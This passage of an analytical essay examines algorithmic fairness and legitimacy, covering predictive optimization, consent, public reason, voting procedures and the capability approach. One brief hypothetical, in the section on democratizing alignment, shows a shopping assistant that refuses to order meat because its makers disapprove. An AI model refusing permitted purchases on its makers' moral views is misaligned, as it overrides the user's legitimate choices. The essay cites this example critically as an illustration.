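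As a result, projects with opposed politics use the same name. Some try to make the police more accountable or to find alternatives to prison, while others predict or classify crimes to help the police. A centre at the University of Southern California described a project on "adversarial groups" by referring to terrorist organisations such as ISIS. The project's only paper was about classifying gang crimes in Los Angeles, using police data that Green calls notoriously biased. Many people in the affected neighbourhoods would consider such a project harmful.

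"Crime is bad" is a view of what is good, if a very simple one, so the examples don't quite show that the movement lacks such a view. A city could reasonably want both less crime and fewer people in prison. The problem arises when these aims conflict, for example when software that catches some gang members also leads the police to stop boys who have never joined a gang. A funder who knows only that both projects are for social good can't tell which one to support. Green chose these cases to make a point, so we can't infer from them how often such conflicts arise.

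He also names an exception, Mechanism Design for Social Good, a research initiative whose stated aim is to improve access to opportunity, especially for communities that have historically had little of it. He doesn't want every data scientist to adopt this aim or any other single definition, and would prefer them to argue openly about their politics.

Green accepts that ethics has never lacked definitions of the good, but he distinguishes the academic subject, which he calls "ethics-in-theory", from "tech-ethics-in-practice". His introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021) describes the second as mostly codes and research ethics, with little moral philosophy. The distinction is fair to philosophers, but it doesn't help data scientists much, since their projects rarely draw on the philosophical literature.

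Others have tried to define "social good". One option is to judge projects by the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending hunger and improving health. Mökander (2021), in *On the Limits of Design*, cites research that found AI could support all of them. The goals are much more specific than "social good", but they don't settle the dispute about the police. Goal 16 includes both reducing violence and building accountable institutions, so people could argue that either kind of project serves it. Mökander notes that even if people agreed on principles for socially good AI, they would still have to decide who should evaluate projects and how.

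### Unwritten values and unused ones

A researcher who publishes a paper on fair lending may never mention what a loan does for the borrower. She may have considered the question and cut the passage to make room for her experiments, or she may have copied her fairness metric from a popular paper without thinking about it. In *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, published on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Ricky Mouser argues that the second is common. He says researchers spend little time choosing metrics, and some metrics succeed for "socially random reasons". Yet each metric counts some things and ignores others, so a researcher who adopts one also adopts the view of fairness built into it. When many researchers report the same metrics, they can seem to have reached a moral agreement, even though nobody discussed it.

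The two versions of the lending paper might be identical, so a reader who counts stated values would find no view of benefit in either. We would also expect a paper to state no such view if the researcher really had managed without one. The counts are therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that research presupposes a view of what is good. They are much better evidence for the practical complaint that readers often can't check which view of benefit a piece of research relies on.

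Writing a value down doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Green cites a small experiment in which reading the ACM's code of ethics didn't change how software engineers behaved. The code makes broad recommendations, such as contributing to human well-being, and a more specific instruction might have worked better.

Mehrotra and colleagues distinguish between the values that designers intend, those they succeed in building into a system, and those that its use brings about. Someone who knew only what hospitals intended the care management software to do would have found nothing wrong with their values. Obermeyer and colleagues had to check the software's scores against medical records to find the problem. Such checks seem uncommon in research on trustworthiness, since 34 of the 43 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues coded did not explicitly report any verification or validation.

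## The reply that legitimacy comes first

Some prominent fairness researchers say openly that even a fair system may not be justified. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan put a chapter called *When is automated decision making legitimate?* before the chapter on fairness metrics in their textbook. It is about whether anyone should use an automated system in a given situation at all. They call this the question of legitimacy and think people should settle it before asking how a system's benefits and burdens fall on different groups.

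Barocas and colleagues argue that if an institution is fundamentally unjust, debating how it treats one group compared with another is at best a waste of time and at worst makes the institution look respectable. Campaigners have often attacked a system by pointing to a disparity, because that argument is easier to win than one about whether the system should exist. Barocas and colleagues warn that this can backfire, since many firms can fairly easily equalise their decisions between groups and then leave the objection to the system itself unanswered.

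Anyone who gives this reply accepts that fairness, at least, is not enough to make a system ethical. The reply is more convincing about what justifies a system than about what to work on first. For example, the study that exposed the bad target in the health program started with a question about distribution, which led to one about the program's purpose. An unjust institution may also take years to change, and improving its program is worthwhile if that keeps a harmless defendant out of jail in the meantime.

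### Two kinds of arbitrary decision

Large organisations usually set rules for who gets a loan or a job, partly to keep officials from deciding arbitrarily. Barocas and colleagues, following Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, distinguish two ways a decision can be arbitrary. The organisation may apply its rules inconsistently, or it may have no good reason for them.

When decisions are inconsistent, two identical applicants can get different answers because they applied on different days or met different officials. Inconsistency also makes it hard for people to plan their lives. Software can help, because it applies the same rule every time, but it can be too rigid. In one American system for allocating home carers, a form asked about foot problems, and the assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee.

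Applying a rule consistently doesn't give a reason for having it. Suppose a coach picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes. Even if he follows this rule perfectly, it is arbitrary because shoe colour doesn't help the team win races.

Put this way, a rule passes the test if it serves the coach's goal, whatever that goal is. But almost any rule serves some goal. If a manufacturer is paying the coach to get its red shoes on television, picking the runners who wear them serves his goal. The ministry that deports the families who will cause the least trouble also has a rule that serves its goal. A fast runner in blue shoes can still call the coach's choice arbitrary, but she has to argue that a coach ought to pick for speed, or that advertising isn't a good enough reason to leave her out, and either way she is arguing about which goals are acceptable.

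In the United States, a government rule that doesn't help achieve the government's stated goals can violate due process. Companies have no matching duty. In theory, competitors will drive out a firm that chooses its staff or customers foolishly. Barocas and colleagues think private decision-makers should still have good reasons when the stakes are high, out of respect for the people affected, which is already a view of what people are owed.

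A rule can also seem wrong even when its goal is acceptable. A death in the family can cause money trouble, which makes a driver more likely to claim on her insurance after a minor accident. Many American states limit how far car insurers may take such events into account, apparently because people shouldn't pay more for a misfortune they didn't cause. An insurer can use its data to show that bereavement predicts claims, but not to decide whether it may charge bereaved drivers more.

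When a decision could seriously affect someone's life, Barocas and colleagues want the decision-maker to check the system's accuracy, give people a way to change the outcome, and explain how the target relates to "goals that all stakeholders can agree on". Taken literally, the last demand is very hard to meet. Defendants, victims and police may all value both safety and liberty, but the court needs a threshold, and they won't agree on where to set it. Somebody also has to decide who the stakeholders are. The ministry fails if they include the families on the deportation list, but has a much better chance if they include only voters.

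### The case against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) applies the idea of legitimacy to "predictive optimization", its term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS is an example. A college's policy of admitting everyone above a fixed test score is not, because it uses no machine learning. Nor is software that learns to mark essays by copying human markers, because it imitates past judgements instead of predicting the future.

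Officials like this approach because it seems to spare them an argument about rules. They choose an outcome, and the data determine the rest. Wang and colleagues imagine a state called West Dakota that abolishes its minimum driving age. Anyone who passes a driving test can get a licence if a program predicts that they are unlikely to have an accident. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers, even with 10% more of them driving.

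Accidents fall at first. But living in a rich neighbourhood predicts safe driving, so the program favours the well-off, and some families move house to improve their children's chances. Because accidents are rare, the developers trained the program on speeding violations instead, and it works less well than they had hoped. Teenagers who fail can't find out why, and those who pass start to believe they are safe drivers and take more risks.

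To see whether real systems had similar problems, the researchers went through 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization. They chose eight that were widely used and had serious effects on people. These systems predict pretrial risk, child maltreatment, job performance, college dropout, loan repayment, suicide, medical need and life insurance risk. The researchers then checked each system for seven flaws.

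| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail, set because of a risk score, can make a defendant more likely to reoffend |
| The target may not match the goal | A salesperson who closes many deals may be rude to customers |
| The training data may not resemble the people the system is used on | In some places that use one pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's data |
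| Nobody can predict some events accurately | A formula with two facts about each defendant did almost as well as COMPAS, which had 137 |
| Adjusting the program doesn't remove the causes of differences between groups | Equalising predictions of who will miss court doesn't help anyone get there |
| Proper appeals use up the money that automation saves | None of the eight systems seemed to offer adequate appeals |
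| People adapt to the score | COMPAS asks defendants whether a hungry person has a right to steal, and they can guess the best answer |

Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every flaw in every system. But in 34 of the 56 combinations of flaw and system, the evidence came from a closely related system or from their own analysis. For the life insurance program, this was true of all seven flaws. They attribute this to companies' secrecy and a lack of research, and say it doesn't make the evidence weak. That may be right, but direct studies would be more persuasive. Wang and colleagues also chose their cases for importance, not at random. Their results are a good reason to be suspicious of a new system of this kind, but they don't show how often such systems do more harm than good.

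On the project's website, Wang and colleagues conclude that people should consider any such system "illegitimate by default" unless its developer can justify how it avoids the flaws. They supply 27 questions for developers to answer. Until now, campaigners have had to prove that a system does harm, usually without access to its data. Developers have the data, or could collect it, so it seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on them.

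The need for justification should vary from case to case. Wang and colleagues would ask more of a government than of a private firm, more of a system that imposes burdens such as jail than of one that hands out opportunities, and more where people can't go elsewhere. A travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday has little to justify. Wang and colleagues also accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave its problems in place or cause other serious harms. Going back to human judges, for example, isn't automatically an improvement, because they also make bad predictions.

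The researchers say only that a system must at least deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promised, because the public accepted it on the basis of those promises. They don't adopt a particular theory of legitimacy. In the abstract of the 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the journal version, Wang and colleagues (2024) say instead that their concerns cause it "to fail on its own terms".

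The newer wording has the advantage of needing hardly any view of what is good for people, since two people who disagree about whether pretrial detention is ever just can agree that a tool doesn't work as advertised. But this criticism doesn't apply to a system that does work as advertised. The mulching company could promise to find lonely old people accurately, evenly and cheaply, and then do it. Wang and colleagues don't have to approve of this, since they treat keeping promises as necessary but not sufficient. They also deliberately leave out objections to whole institutions, such as the criminal justice system, because the people in charge of a single tool can say that those are not theirs to fix.

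Wang and colleagues appeal to values again when they describe an alternative they like. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States allocated scarce vaccines by broad categories, such as health workers, older people and essential workers, rather than by each person's predicted risk of death. Health workers were near the front partly because they were in danger and partly, Wang and colleagues say, because their bravery had earned it. A program that predicts deaths doesn't account for what people deserve unless someone designs it to. The categories also involved value judgements, but anyone could understand and argue about them.

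### Who holds the power, how they use it and what for

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) hold that it isn't enough for a system to work as advertised, serve a good purpose and treat everyone fairly, though many critics would be satisfied with that. They draw on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who defines power in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. He thinks we would have cause for concern even if everyone who held power through AI used it for justified aims.

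Stone and Mittelstadt take three questions about power from Lazar: whether the right person holds it, whether they use it in the right way, and whether they use it for the right ends. They reserve the word "legitimacy" for the first question. If Magistrate Smith sets a defendant's bail, the defendant can ask why Smith gets to decide rather than a passer-by called Joe. Saying that Smith is careful and wants to protect the public doesn't answer that question, because the same may be true of Joe.

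In their best example, you are an excellent investor and care about your friend, who spends impulsively and likes risky bets. You would manage her money honestly and better than she does, but you still aren't entitled to take over her accounts. She could admit that you would make her richer and still object.

Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how someone uses power, while the textbook's demand for acceptable goals concerns what they use it for. Stone and Mittelstadt complain that Barocas and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, offer these as conditions of legitimacy and barely discuss who should be in charge. They worry that a company with a fair and accurate program will seem entitled to run it.

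This disagreement is partly about the word "legitimacy". Barocas and colleagues use it for whether anyone should use a system at all, and a full answer to that would cover all three questions. Wang and colleagues do object that courts and agencies can hand policy decisions to private developers without noticing. But Stone and Mittelstadt are right that a system with a good method and a good aim can still leave someone with a complaint.

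COMPAS shows why the complaint matters, because courts in many parts of the United States used it. Lazar points out that Northpointe's chief executive could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. Previously, nobody could have done that without going through legislatures or courts. Even if the executive chose wisely, a defendant could still ask what right Northpointe had to make that choice, and comparing error rates would not settle that question.

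The question of who has the right to decide has less force in some other cases. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that employers, lenders and insurers may already have a legitimate power to choose among applicants under existing law. They are concerned with powers that automation creates or changes. A shop that builds its own interview software probably has the right to pick its staff, and applicants who complain that the software demeans them are objecting to how it treats them rather than to the shop's right to choose.

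Stone and Mittelstadt also distinguish being legitimate from seeming legitimate. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct became public. People may be especially bad at judging whether automated systems are legitimate, because these systems look objective, are often secret and quickly become part of daily life. A survey that found wide support for a risk score would therefore not show that anyone was entitled to use it.

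More recent papers propose different sources for the missing authority. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) requires every chain of authorisation to end with a human decision-maker. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of a system that allocates resources without discrimination, but towards a goal that the affected community had no say in. These requirements are sensible, but they don't guarantee a good system, because the decision-maker or the community may want something terrible.

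### Whether people can consent to a scoring system

Your friend could solve the problem by asking you to look after her money. Consent is an obvious way to make power legitimate, and private companies already rely on it when they sign contracts. Stone and Mittelstadt say valid consent must be informed and voluntary, and they doubt that consent to automated decisions is usually either.

People often don't know that a program is scoring them, and they can't consent to something they don't know about. A company could tell them, but the program may be too complicated for most people to understand. They would also need to know what data it learned from and what the company does with the score. Better disclosure would help with some of this, but Stone and Mittelstadt think part of the public would still be unable or unwilling to learn enough.

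Consent is voluntary only if people have a reasonable alternative. A defendant who dislikes a court's software can't take his case to another court. If every call centre in a town uses the same interview tool, someone who needs that sort of work can't avoid it either. If one call centre 30 miles away still interviews people in person, only applicants with a car can refuse the software. People with little money are therefore the least able to give valid consent, and the most likely to face a system that nobody was entitled to use on them.

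Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best justify systems that matter little, because people can reasonably do without what those systems offer. This seems right, but it depends on a judgement about what people can do without. Most of us would say that someone can give up personalised film recommendations but not cancer treatment, because we think treatment matters much more to a person's life. We therefore can't tell a free choice from a forced one without some view of what is good for people, though consent might have seemed to leave that for each person to decide.

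Stone and Mittelstadt find consent too weak for important decisions, so they turn to public reason and democratic authorisation. They think public reason leaves too many questions open, but are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation.

### Whether a legitimate authority can run a bad system

Suppose the food lottery, like the marriage law, wins a fair referendum, and the elected government runs it exactly as the voters approved. If democratic approval can give anyone the right to hold power, this government seems to have it, but the killing is still wrong.

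Stone and Mittelstadt can accept this, because they treat the ends of power as a separate limit that applies even to legitimate authorities. They also give an example of the reverse, in which the apartheid government of South Africa had no right to rule but was justified in enforcing the law against murder in order to prevent murder. Brinkmann similarly notes that legitimate institutions may sometimes act illegitimately, and that illegitimate ones might be allowed to do certain things. So if regulators added this kind of legitimacy to fairness, accountability and transparency, the food lottery could satisfy all four criteria.

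Some philosophers understand legitimacy more broadly. According to Harvard Magazine's *Leadership without good judgment undermines government legitimacy*, the political theorist Arthur Applbaum believes a government's right to rule depends on how it uses its power as well as how it gained it. On a view like this, a government that killed people for food could lose its right to rule, or at least its right to run the lottery. We would then have to judge what the government does before calling it legitimate.

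The reply therefore doesn't escape the presupposition claim. Barocas and colleagues need to know which goals are acceptable. Stone and Mittelstadt try to keep legitimacy apart from goals, but they assume that people are free and equal, so anyone with power over others must be able to justify having it. Somebody who thought the wise should rule the foolish would see nothing wrong with taking over a friend's accounts. Who should hold power depends on what people owe one another, even if it doesn't depend on what is good for them.

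The friend's example should also worry the critics, because you know what is good for her, or at least for her finances, and still have no right to act on it. If the designers of the British liver scheme replaced the five-year limit with a perfect measure of benefit, a patient could agree with every number and still ask who had put the designers in charge of the measure. The friend can object without a theory of value. She only has to show that the accounts are hers, not that running her own life is worth more than the extra money.

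## The reply that a fair procedure can settle values

If the designers of the liver scheme had no right to choose its measure of benefit, somebody else has to choose it. Patients could meet to discuss it, but they would probably disagree about how much urgency or blame should count, even if they all knew the same facts and had thought carefully about them. Doctors could not allocate any livers if they had to wait until everyone agreed on a theory of value.

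A fair procedure might take the place of agreement. Everyone gets a say, the organisers follow the rules, and people accept the result even if they would have chosen differently. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), a paper on programs that choose on behalf of several parties, recommends that designers ask "whose preferences shaped the decision?" instead of asking which distribution of rewards is best.

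*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) explains why settling values by a fair procedure is attractive. If we were certain that a rule was right, we could justify imposing it by showing that it was. But reasonable people disagree about which reasons matter, how much they matter and whether such questions have right answers. This leaves a "justificatory gap", which supporters of democratic approaches hope to fill by giving everyone affected a say. Suppose a shopping assistant refuses to order meat because its makers disapprove of eating it. Unless its owner has another easy way to buy meat, he has to live by the makers' values, even though they can't prove to him that those values are correct.

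### Cake, trials and bets

A fair procedure can replace a theory only if the procedure itself makes the result right. Rawls uses three examples in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999) to explain when this happens.

When several people share a cake, one of them can cut it and take the last piece. If he wants as much as he can get and has a steady hand, he will cut equal slices. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice, because we know in advance what the right result is and have a procedure that is sure to produce it.

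A criminal trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime, but no rules of evidence can guarantee that result, so a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man.

In pure procedural justice, a result is right only because a fair procedure produced it. If people make a series of fair bets, the resulting division of money is fair, whatever it is. Rawls adds that the bets must favour neither side, that everyone must bet voluntarily and that nobody may cheat. The betting also has to take place. I can't justify taking my neighbour's savings by pointing out that he might have lost them to me in a fair game.

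Enforcing a group fairness metric in software is like dividing the cake. The developer knows which rates should be equal and can adjust the program until they are. But cutting the cake this way gives the right result only if equal slices are right. If one of the people hasn't eaten for two days, perhaps she should have more.

Most predictions resemble a criminal trial, in which a fair procedure can still reach the wrong result. A clinic wants to vaccinate the people who would otherwise catch flu, and a court wants to detain the people who would otherwise commit serious crimes. If the court detains a harmless man, it has made a mistake, however carefully it followed its procedure.

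Choosing a risk threshold is more like the bet, since nobody can look up the correct number. But some numbers seem clearly wrong, such as one that would jail everybody. Rawls's fourth category, quasi-pure procedural justice, fits this better. Principles of justice rule out some laws but leave a range of acceptable ones, and a law within that range is just if a legislature has properly enacted it under a just constitution. Rawls relies on this category when his principles don't determine how much weight to give self-respect compared with other primary goods.

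The food lottery fails Rawls's conditions for a fair bet because nobody agreed to play, even though everyone faces the same chance of death. Those conditions are moral, so even in the pure case we need some idea of what people may do to each other before we can call a procedure fair.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

A different proposal is to restrict the reasons that people may use. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, considers a bank whose software has refused someone a loan. The bank has to justify the refusal, and the applicant can judge whether its answer is good enough. The bank might cite the past success of its machine learning methods, the research behind a psychometric test or, in Binns's fanciful example, divine providence, but the applicant might not believe in any of them.

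Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the applicant's always do, anyone with unusual standards could reject even the most accurate and responsible system. Binns's solution is public reason, which means justification by considerations that all reasonable citizens could accept despite their differing views of the good life. These might include equal basic liberty and equality of opportunity, but not the teachings of a particular religion. In an example Binns borrows from the philosopher David Estlund, even if the Pope had a direct line to God, this wouldn't make it acceptable to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

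Suppose landlords have often refused tenants of a certain religion, and a rental agency trains its software on their decisions. The agency can't defend the resulting scores in terms that everyone could accept. If it removes the bias, other tenants may find it harder to rent a flat, but they can't defend their old advantage in those terms either.

Binns also applies public reason to factual claims. In a European case about insurance, being a woman was correlated with safer driving but wasn't the "real cause" of it. People can reasonably disagree about whether a correlation alone justifies charging someone more, and Binns thinks it may help to ask which scientific claims are widely accepted.

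One objection is that discrimination laws already serve this purpose. Binns replies that legislators can't foresee how every system will develop, and that requiring developers to state their goals and constraints can reveal a violation early. He calls public reason only "a partial answer".

Stone and Mittelstadt think public reason leaves out most of what a developer has to decide. Rawls intended it for fundamental questions, such as which basic rights citizens have. He wanted shared reasons to be complete, or able to answer most of the questions people used them for, and he thought this was much harder for detailed policies. Automated systems raise many detailed questions. For example, a court has to decide how many false positives it will accept to avoid one false negative, and the answer depends partly on what jail does to people's work, health and families.

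In the earlier example of 1,000 defendants, the court detained nobody at one ratio of costs and 500 people at another. Supporters of either ratio can appeal to liberty and public safety, which all reasonable citizens accept as reasons. Public reason rules out jailing people for their religion, but it doesn't help the court choose between the ratios.

Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that such choices must rest on private reasons, which come from people's own moral, religious or philosophical outlooks. That may be too strong, because two people with the same outlook could disagree about how bad a month in jail is. Either way, the shared reasons don't determine a threshold.

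They allow two exceptions. Members of a profession may share enough beliefs to settle more questions, and some systems may be so important that they belong to the basic structure of society, where public reason works best. The second exception doesn't seem to help with bail. Whether a court may detain people is about as fundamental as a political question can be, but public reason still leaves the number undecided.

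### Giving everyone an equal say

When shared reasons can't settle a question, people can vote. Stone and Mittelstadt call this democratic authorisation and are more hopeful about it. They think the main objection to power is that some people get to decide for others, not that it limits freedom, since any common rule limits somebody's freedom. If everyone has equal influence over a decision, nobody stands above anyone else, even if the decision turns out badly.

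Other defenders of voting hope it will also produce better decisions. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

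Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters influence one another, and that a panel of experts could use the same theorem. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which is a problem for people who turned to voting because they doubted that there is one.

Stone and Mittelstadt also answer practical objections. Millions of people can't vote on every program, but they can elect representatives on clear promises and remove them later. Rich people have more influence than poor people, but an imperfect democracy can still give a system some legitimacy. Although voters and politicians lack technical knowledge, a legislature can set limits and leave the details to experts, as it does when it regulates insurers without setting anyone's premium. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes a related case for guiding AI systems by existing law, because the public in a democracy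 has indirectly chosen the values in that law and courts have ways to balance those values when they conflict.

The comparison with insurers is sensible, but it works only if legislators can tell which details involve a choice of values. The five-year limit in the British liver score looked like a technical response to missing records. If Parliament had told the experts to maximise benefit and left the rest to them, they could have chosen the same limit.

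Green wants data scientists to argue openly about their politics, by which he means whatever affects people's rights, status and resources. On this view, an engineer who refuses to take sides is still helping to keep things as they are. A senior researcher on the gang-crime software answered "It's basic research" when critics warned that the software could harm minority communities. Green thinks there is no "intrinsically correct answer" to which effects of technology are desirable, and that people can only decide through deliberation and debate.

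Green has a view about where the debate should end. He wants data scientists' work to promote social justice, which he understands as the elimination of oppression. If a city held a long and open debate and then bought the gang-crime software, he would presumably still object. That position is consistent, but it means he must rely on more than deliberation.

### Learning values by choosing

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, gives a reason to doubt that people could state their values in advance, even if they were willing. He imagines an administrator responsible for inflation policy. In theory, the administrator would rank everything that matters, such as full employment, business profits and small savings, and work out how much of one is worth how much of another. The administrator would then compare every possible policy, from strict control of all prices to no control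 at all. In practice, the administrator might aim to keep prices level, give some thought to employment and ignore nearly everything else.

Lindblom defends the second approach as more than a way to save time. He thinks officials have to learn their values by choosing between policies, because how much people care about one value compared with another depends on how much of each they already have.

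Suppose a benefits office takes 60 days to decide a claim and gets 2% of claims wrong. Its officials would accept 3% to reduce the wait to 50 days. If the office instead took 20 days and got 12% wrong, they would refuse to go to 13% to reduce the wait to 10 days. Both choices seem reasonable. Now a software developer asks the officials for one measure of harm to minimise, and suggests

$$L = a\,t + b\,e$$

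where $t$ is the wait in days, $e$ is the percentage of wrong decisions, and $a$ and $b$ are fixed weights. The first choice requires $10a > b$, because ten days matter more than one percentage point. The second requires $10a < b$. No pair of weights fits both, so the software would sometimes make a choice that the officials reject. A more complicated formula could fit, but the officials would have to make many such choices before anyone could write it.

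When officials make decisions without software, they can agree that a policy is good without agreeing on what it is for. Narayanan points out that they can't do this with software because they must first give it a goal, as with the liver score.

Another of Narayanan's examples shows how this can go wrong. A study argued that giving scarce COVID-19 vaccines to the most socially active people would save far more lives than giving them to the oldest. An official might readily agree to the goal of saving the most lives, then change her mind when she saw that it put 25-year-olds who go to a lot of parties ahead of frail 85-year-olds. Or she might decide the goal was right after all. Either way, she would know more about her values than when she agreed to the goal.

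Narayanan suggests that officials may have to set goals while developers build and test the model, so that the officials can see which policies each goal leads to. He wants the result to be a considered compromise that the public can understand. He would leave disputes about values, such as the one over Amazon's delivery areas, to democratic politics. He expects fierce resistance to a fairness criterion that most people dislike, however brilliant the philosophical case for it. Such resistance is a good reason for philosophers to try to persuade the public, but it doesn't show that the public is right.

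Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, distinguish two situations. Sometimes people already have a standard that the designers don't know, and more data, such as records of officials' choices, can reveal it. At other times there is no agreed standard yet, and people have to make one. Dobbe and colleagues believe that values often emerge as people use a system, so those affected need ways to get its design changed. They also call deliberation the goal of AI safety and not just the means to it, which seems too strong, because patients waiting for a liver may want a say in how doctors allocate livers but mostly want a transplant.

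If Lindblom is right, people can make sensible choices between values without ranking them first. That would seriously challenge the claim that a theory of value has to come before any decision. Officials would still be relying on values, though, since those who refuse to let errors rise to 13% must think that wrong decisions hurt people.

### Voting on how to vote

A group that wants to settle its values by a fair procedure has to choose the procedure. Suppose 100 citizens are voting on how high a defendant's risk must be before a court may detain him.

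| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| 35 | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| 25 | 50% | 90% | 30% |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the threshold is 30%. In a run-off between the top two, the 25 voters in the last row switch to 90%, which wins by 60 votes to 40. If the citizens compare the options in pairs, 50% wins, beating 30% by 60 to 40 and 90% by 65 to 35. Each procedure counts everyone's vote equally, so the citizens can't use the ideal of equal influence to choose between them.

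If they vote on which procedure to use, they will need a procedure for that vote too. They can all see which threshold each procedure leads to, so those who care only about the threshold will rank the procedures in the same order as the thresholds. The second vote will then have the same table of rankings as the first.

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) distinguishes public processes that only give advice from those that bind the people in charge or control the procedure itself, which it calls "metagovernance". More control of this sort would give citizens more power, but it wouldn't end the regress. Steingrüber and Baum describe a deeper version, which they call the bootstrapping problem. Any recognisably democratic procedure assumes, for instance, that voters should be free and equal. A vote can't justify that assumption to someone who rejects it, because they have no reason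 to accept the vote.

The citizens can't avoid the problem by refusing to decide. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, discuss the political philosopher Fabienne Peter, who considers the view that every decision is illegitimate unless we have decisive grounds for it. Peter points out that adopting this view would itself be a political decision, and we could ask whether that decision was legitimate.

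In practice, people stop the regress somewhere. The citizens could keep the voting rule they have always used, or draw lots between the three, and nobody would have much of a complaint. They couldn't reasonably stop at a rule that gave Black citizens half a vote, because that rule, unlike the other three, doesn't treat citizens as equals. To see why equal treatment matters, the citizens need a view of what they owe one another, but not a theory of the good. As Steingrüber and Baum suggest in discussing coercion, people who are unsure about most moral questions can still be fairly sure about a few.

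### What a vote cannot make right

*Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI systems should follow, notes that majorities have sometimes endorsed exclusionary and discriminatory norms, and that a legitimate process can produce bad norms. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* similarly holds that an open process doesn't justify its results if one group does badly for years.

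Rawls also rejects the idea that "what the majority wills is right", although he thinks some form of majority rule is the best available way to make laws. Even an ideal legislature, like a trial, can follow its rules and reach the wrong result. Citizens may have a duty to obey a law they voted against, but they don't have to believe it is just.

Rubel and colleagues think some decisions are too harmful, or too damaging to democracy, for any vote to make them legitimate. They largely accept Peter's view that a decision should reflect what is right if we can establish it, and that we should vote only when we can't. They add that a vote on a bitterly disputed subject such as abortion may end the dispute for a while without giving the losers a good reason to accept the result.

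This fits well with Rawls's idea of an acceptable range. A referendum could properly choose between thresholds of 50% and 90% if both are within the range, but it couldn't make the food lottery acceptable. But somebody has to decide where the range ends. Steingrüber and Baum worry that the limits will be too weak if they include only what everybody agrees on. Nearly everyone would forbid killing people for food, but people agree much less about how many harmless people a court may jail. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public participation, at least in some settings, though they leave open which questions should go to whom.

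The presupposition claim therefore holds only in a modest form. If the 100 citizens compare the thresholds in pairs, the court will use 50%, although 75 of them thought another number was better. Under the simple formula, 50% is the right threshold only if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, which most of the citizens may not believe. The court can still apply the threshold and defend it as the result of a fair vote, without any shared theory of value.

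But the citizens couldn't have ranked the thresholds sensibly without some view of how bad jail and crime are. They also needed a view of what they owe one another to justify giving everyone an equal vote and keeping some options off the ballot. Their decision will send a harmless defendant with an estimated risk of 55% to jail. He can accept that the vote was fair and still argue that the threshold should have been 90%, but to do so he will have to say how bad it is to be locked up.

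## The reply that states a theory of value: welfare, capabilities and rights

The defendant and the court that locks him up could each use a theory of value to say how bad it is to be locked up, and then see where they disagree. London and Heidari offer such a theory for AI. They argue that any system has drawbacks, which nobody can justify unless the system does some good, so designers should be able to say what good it does and for whom. Their theory is a mathematical model of the capability view, meant to give engineers and ethicists a common vocabulary. They warn against programming it into a computer to certify systems automatically.

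### What a person can do and be

On the capability view, counting what people own isn't enough, because the same thing is worth more to some people than to others. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) gives the example of a bicycle, which greatly extends what someone can do in the Netherlands but not in a desert.

London and Heidari's main example is an older adult with a smart home assistant. We can call her Ruth and suppose she is 81, lives alone and is starting to lose her memory.

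| Symbol | Meaning | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Resources | Her flat, her pension, library books, the assistant |
| $c$ | Personal characteristics | She walks and reads well, but forgets what she has bought |
| $s$ | Social conditions | There is a bus to the shops, and friends live nearby |
| $f$ | A way of using resources | She can use her kitchen to feed herself or to give dinners |
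| $b$ | Functionings, the things she does and is | Being well fed, entertaining friends |

Her functionings depend on everything above them in the table:

$$b = f(x; s, c)$$

If $X$ contains every bundle of resources she could get and $F$ every way she could use them, her freedom is the set of all the lives she could lead:

$$Q = \{\, f(x; s, c) : x \in X,\ f \in F \,\}$$

Ruth can choose $x$ and $f$ today, but she can't choose her memory or the bus timetable. As her memory fails, $Q$ shrinks, even though her kitchen and pension stay the same. Someone who wants to help could give her a device, treat her memory loss or improve the bus service, and London and Heidari think the question of which is best is always an ethical one.

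They then describe two things to which everyone is entitled. One is a basic minimum. They follow Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, use of the senses, imagination and thought, emotions, practical reason, affiliation with others, a relationship with other species, play, and control over one's environment. Let $r(b)$ be how far a way of living gives Ruth each of the ten, and let $\theta$ be the ten minimum levels. Her real freedom is the part of $Q$ that meets every minimum:

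$$Q^* = \{\, b \in Q : r(b) \ge \theta \,\}$$

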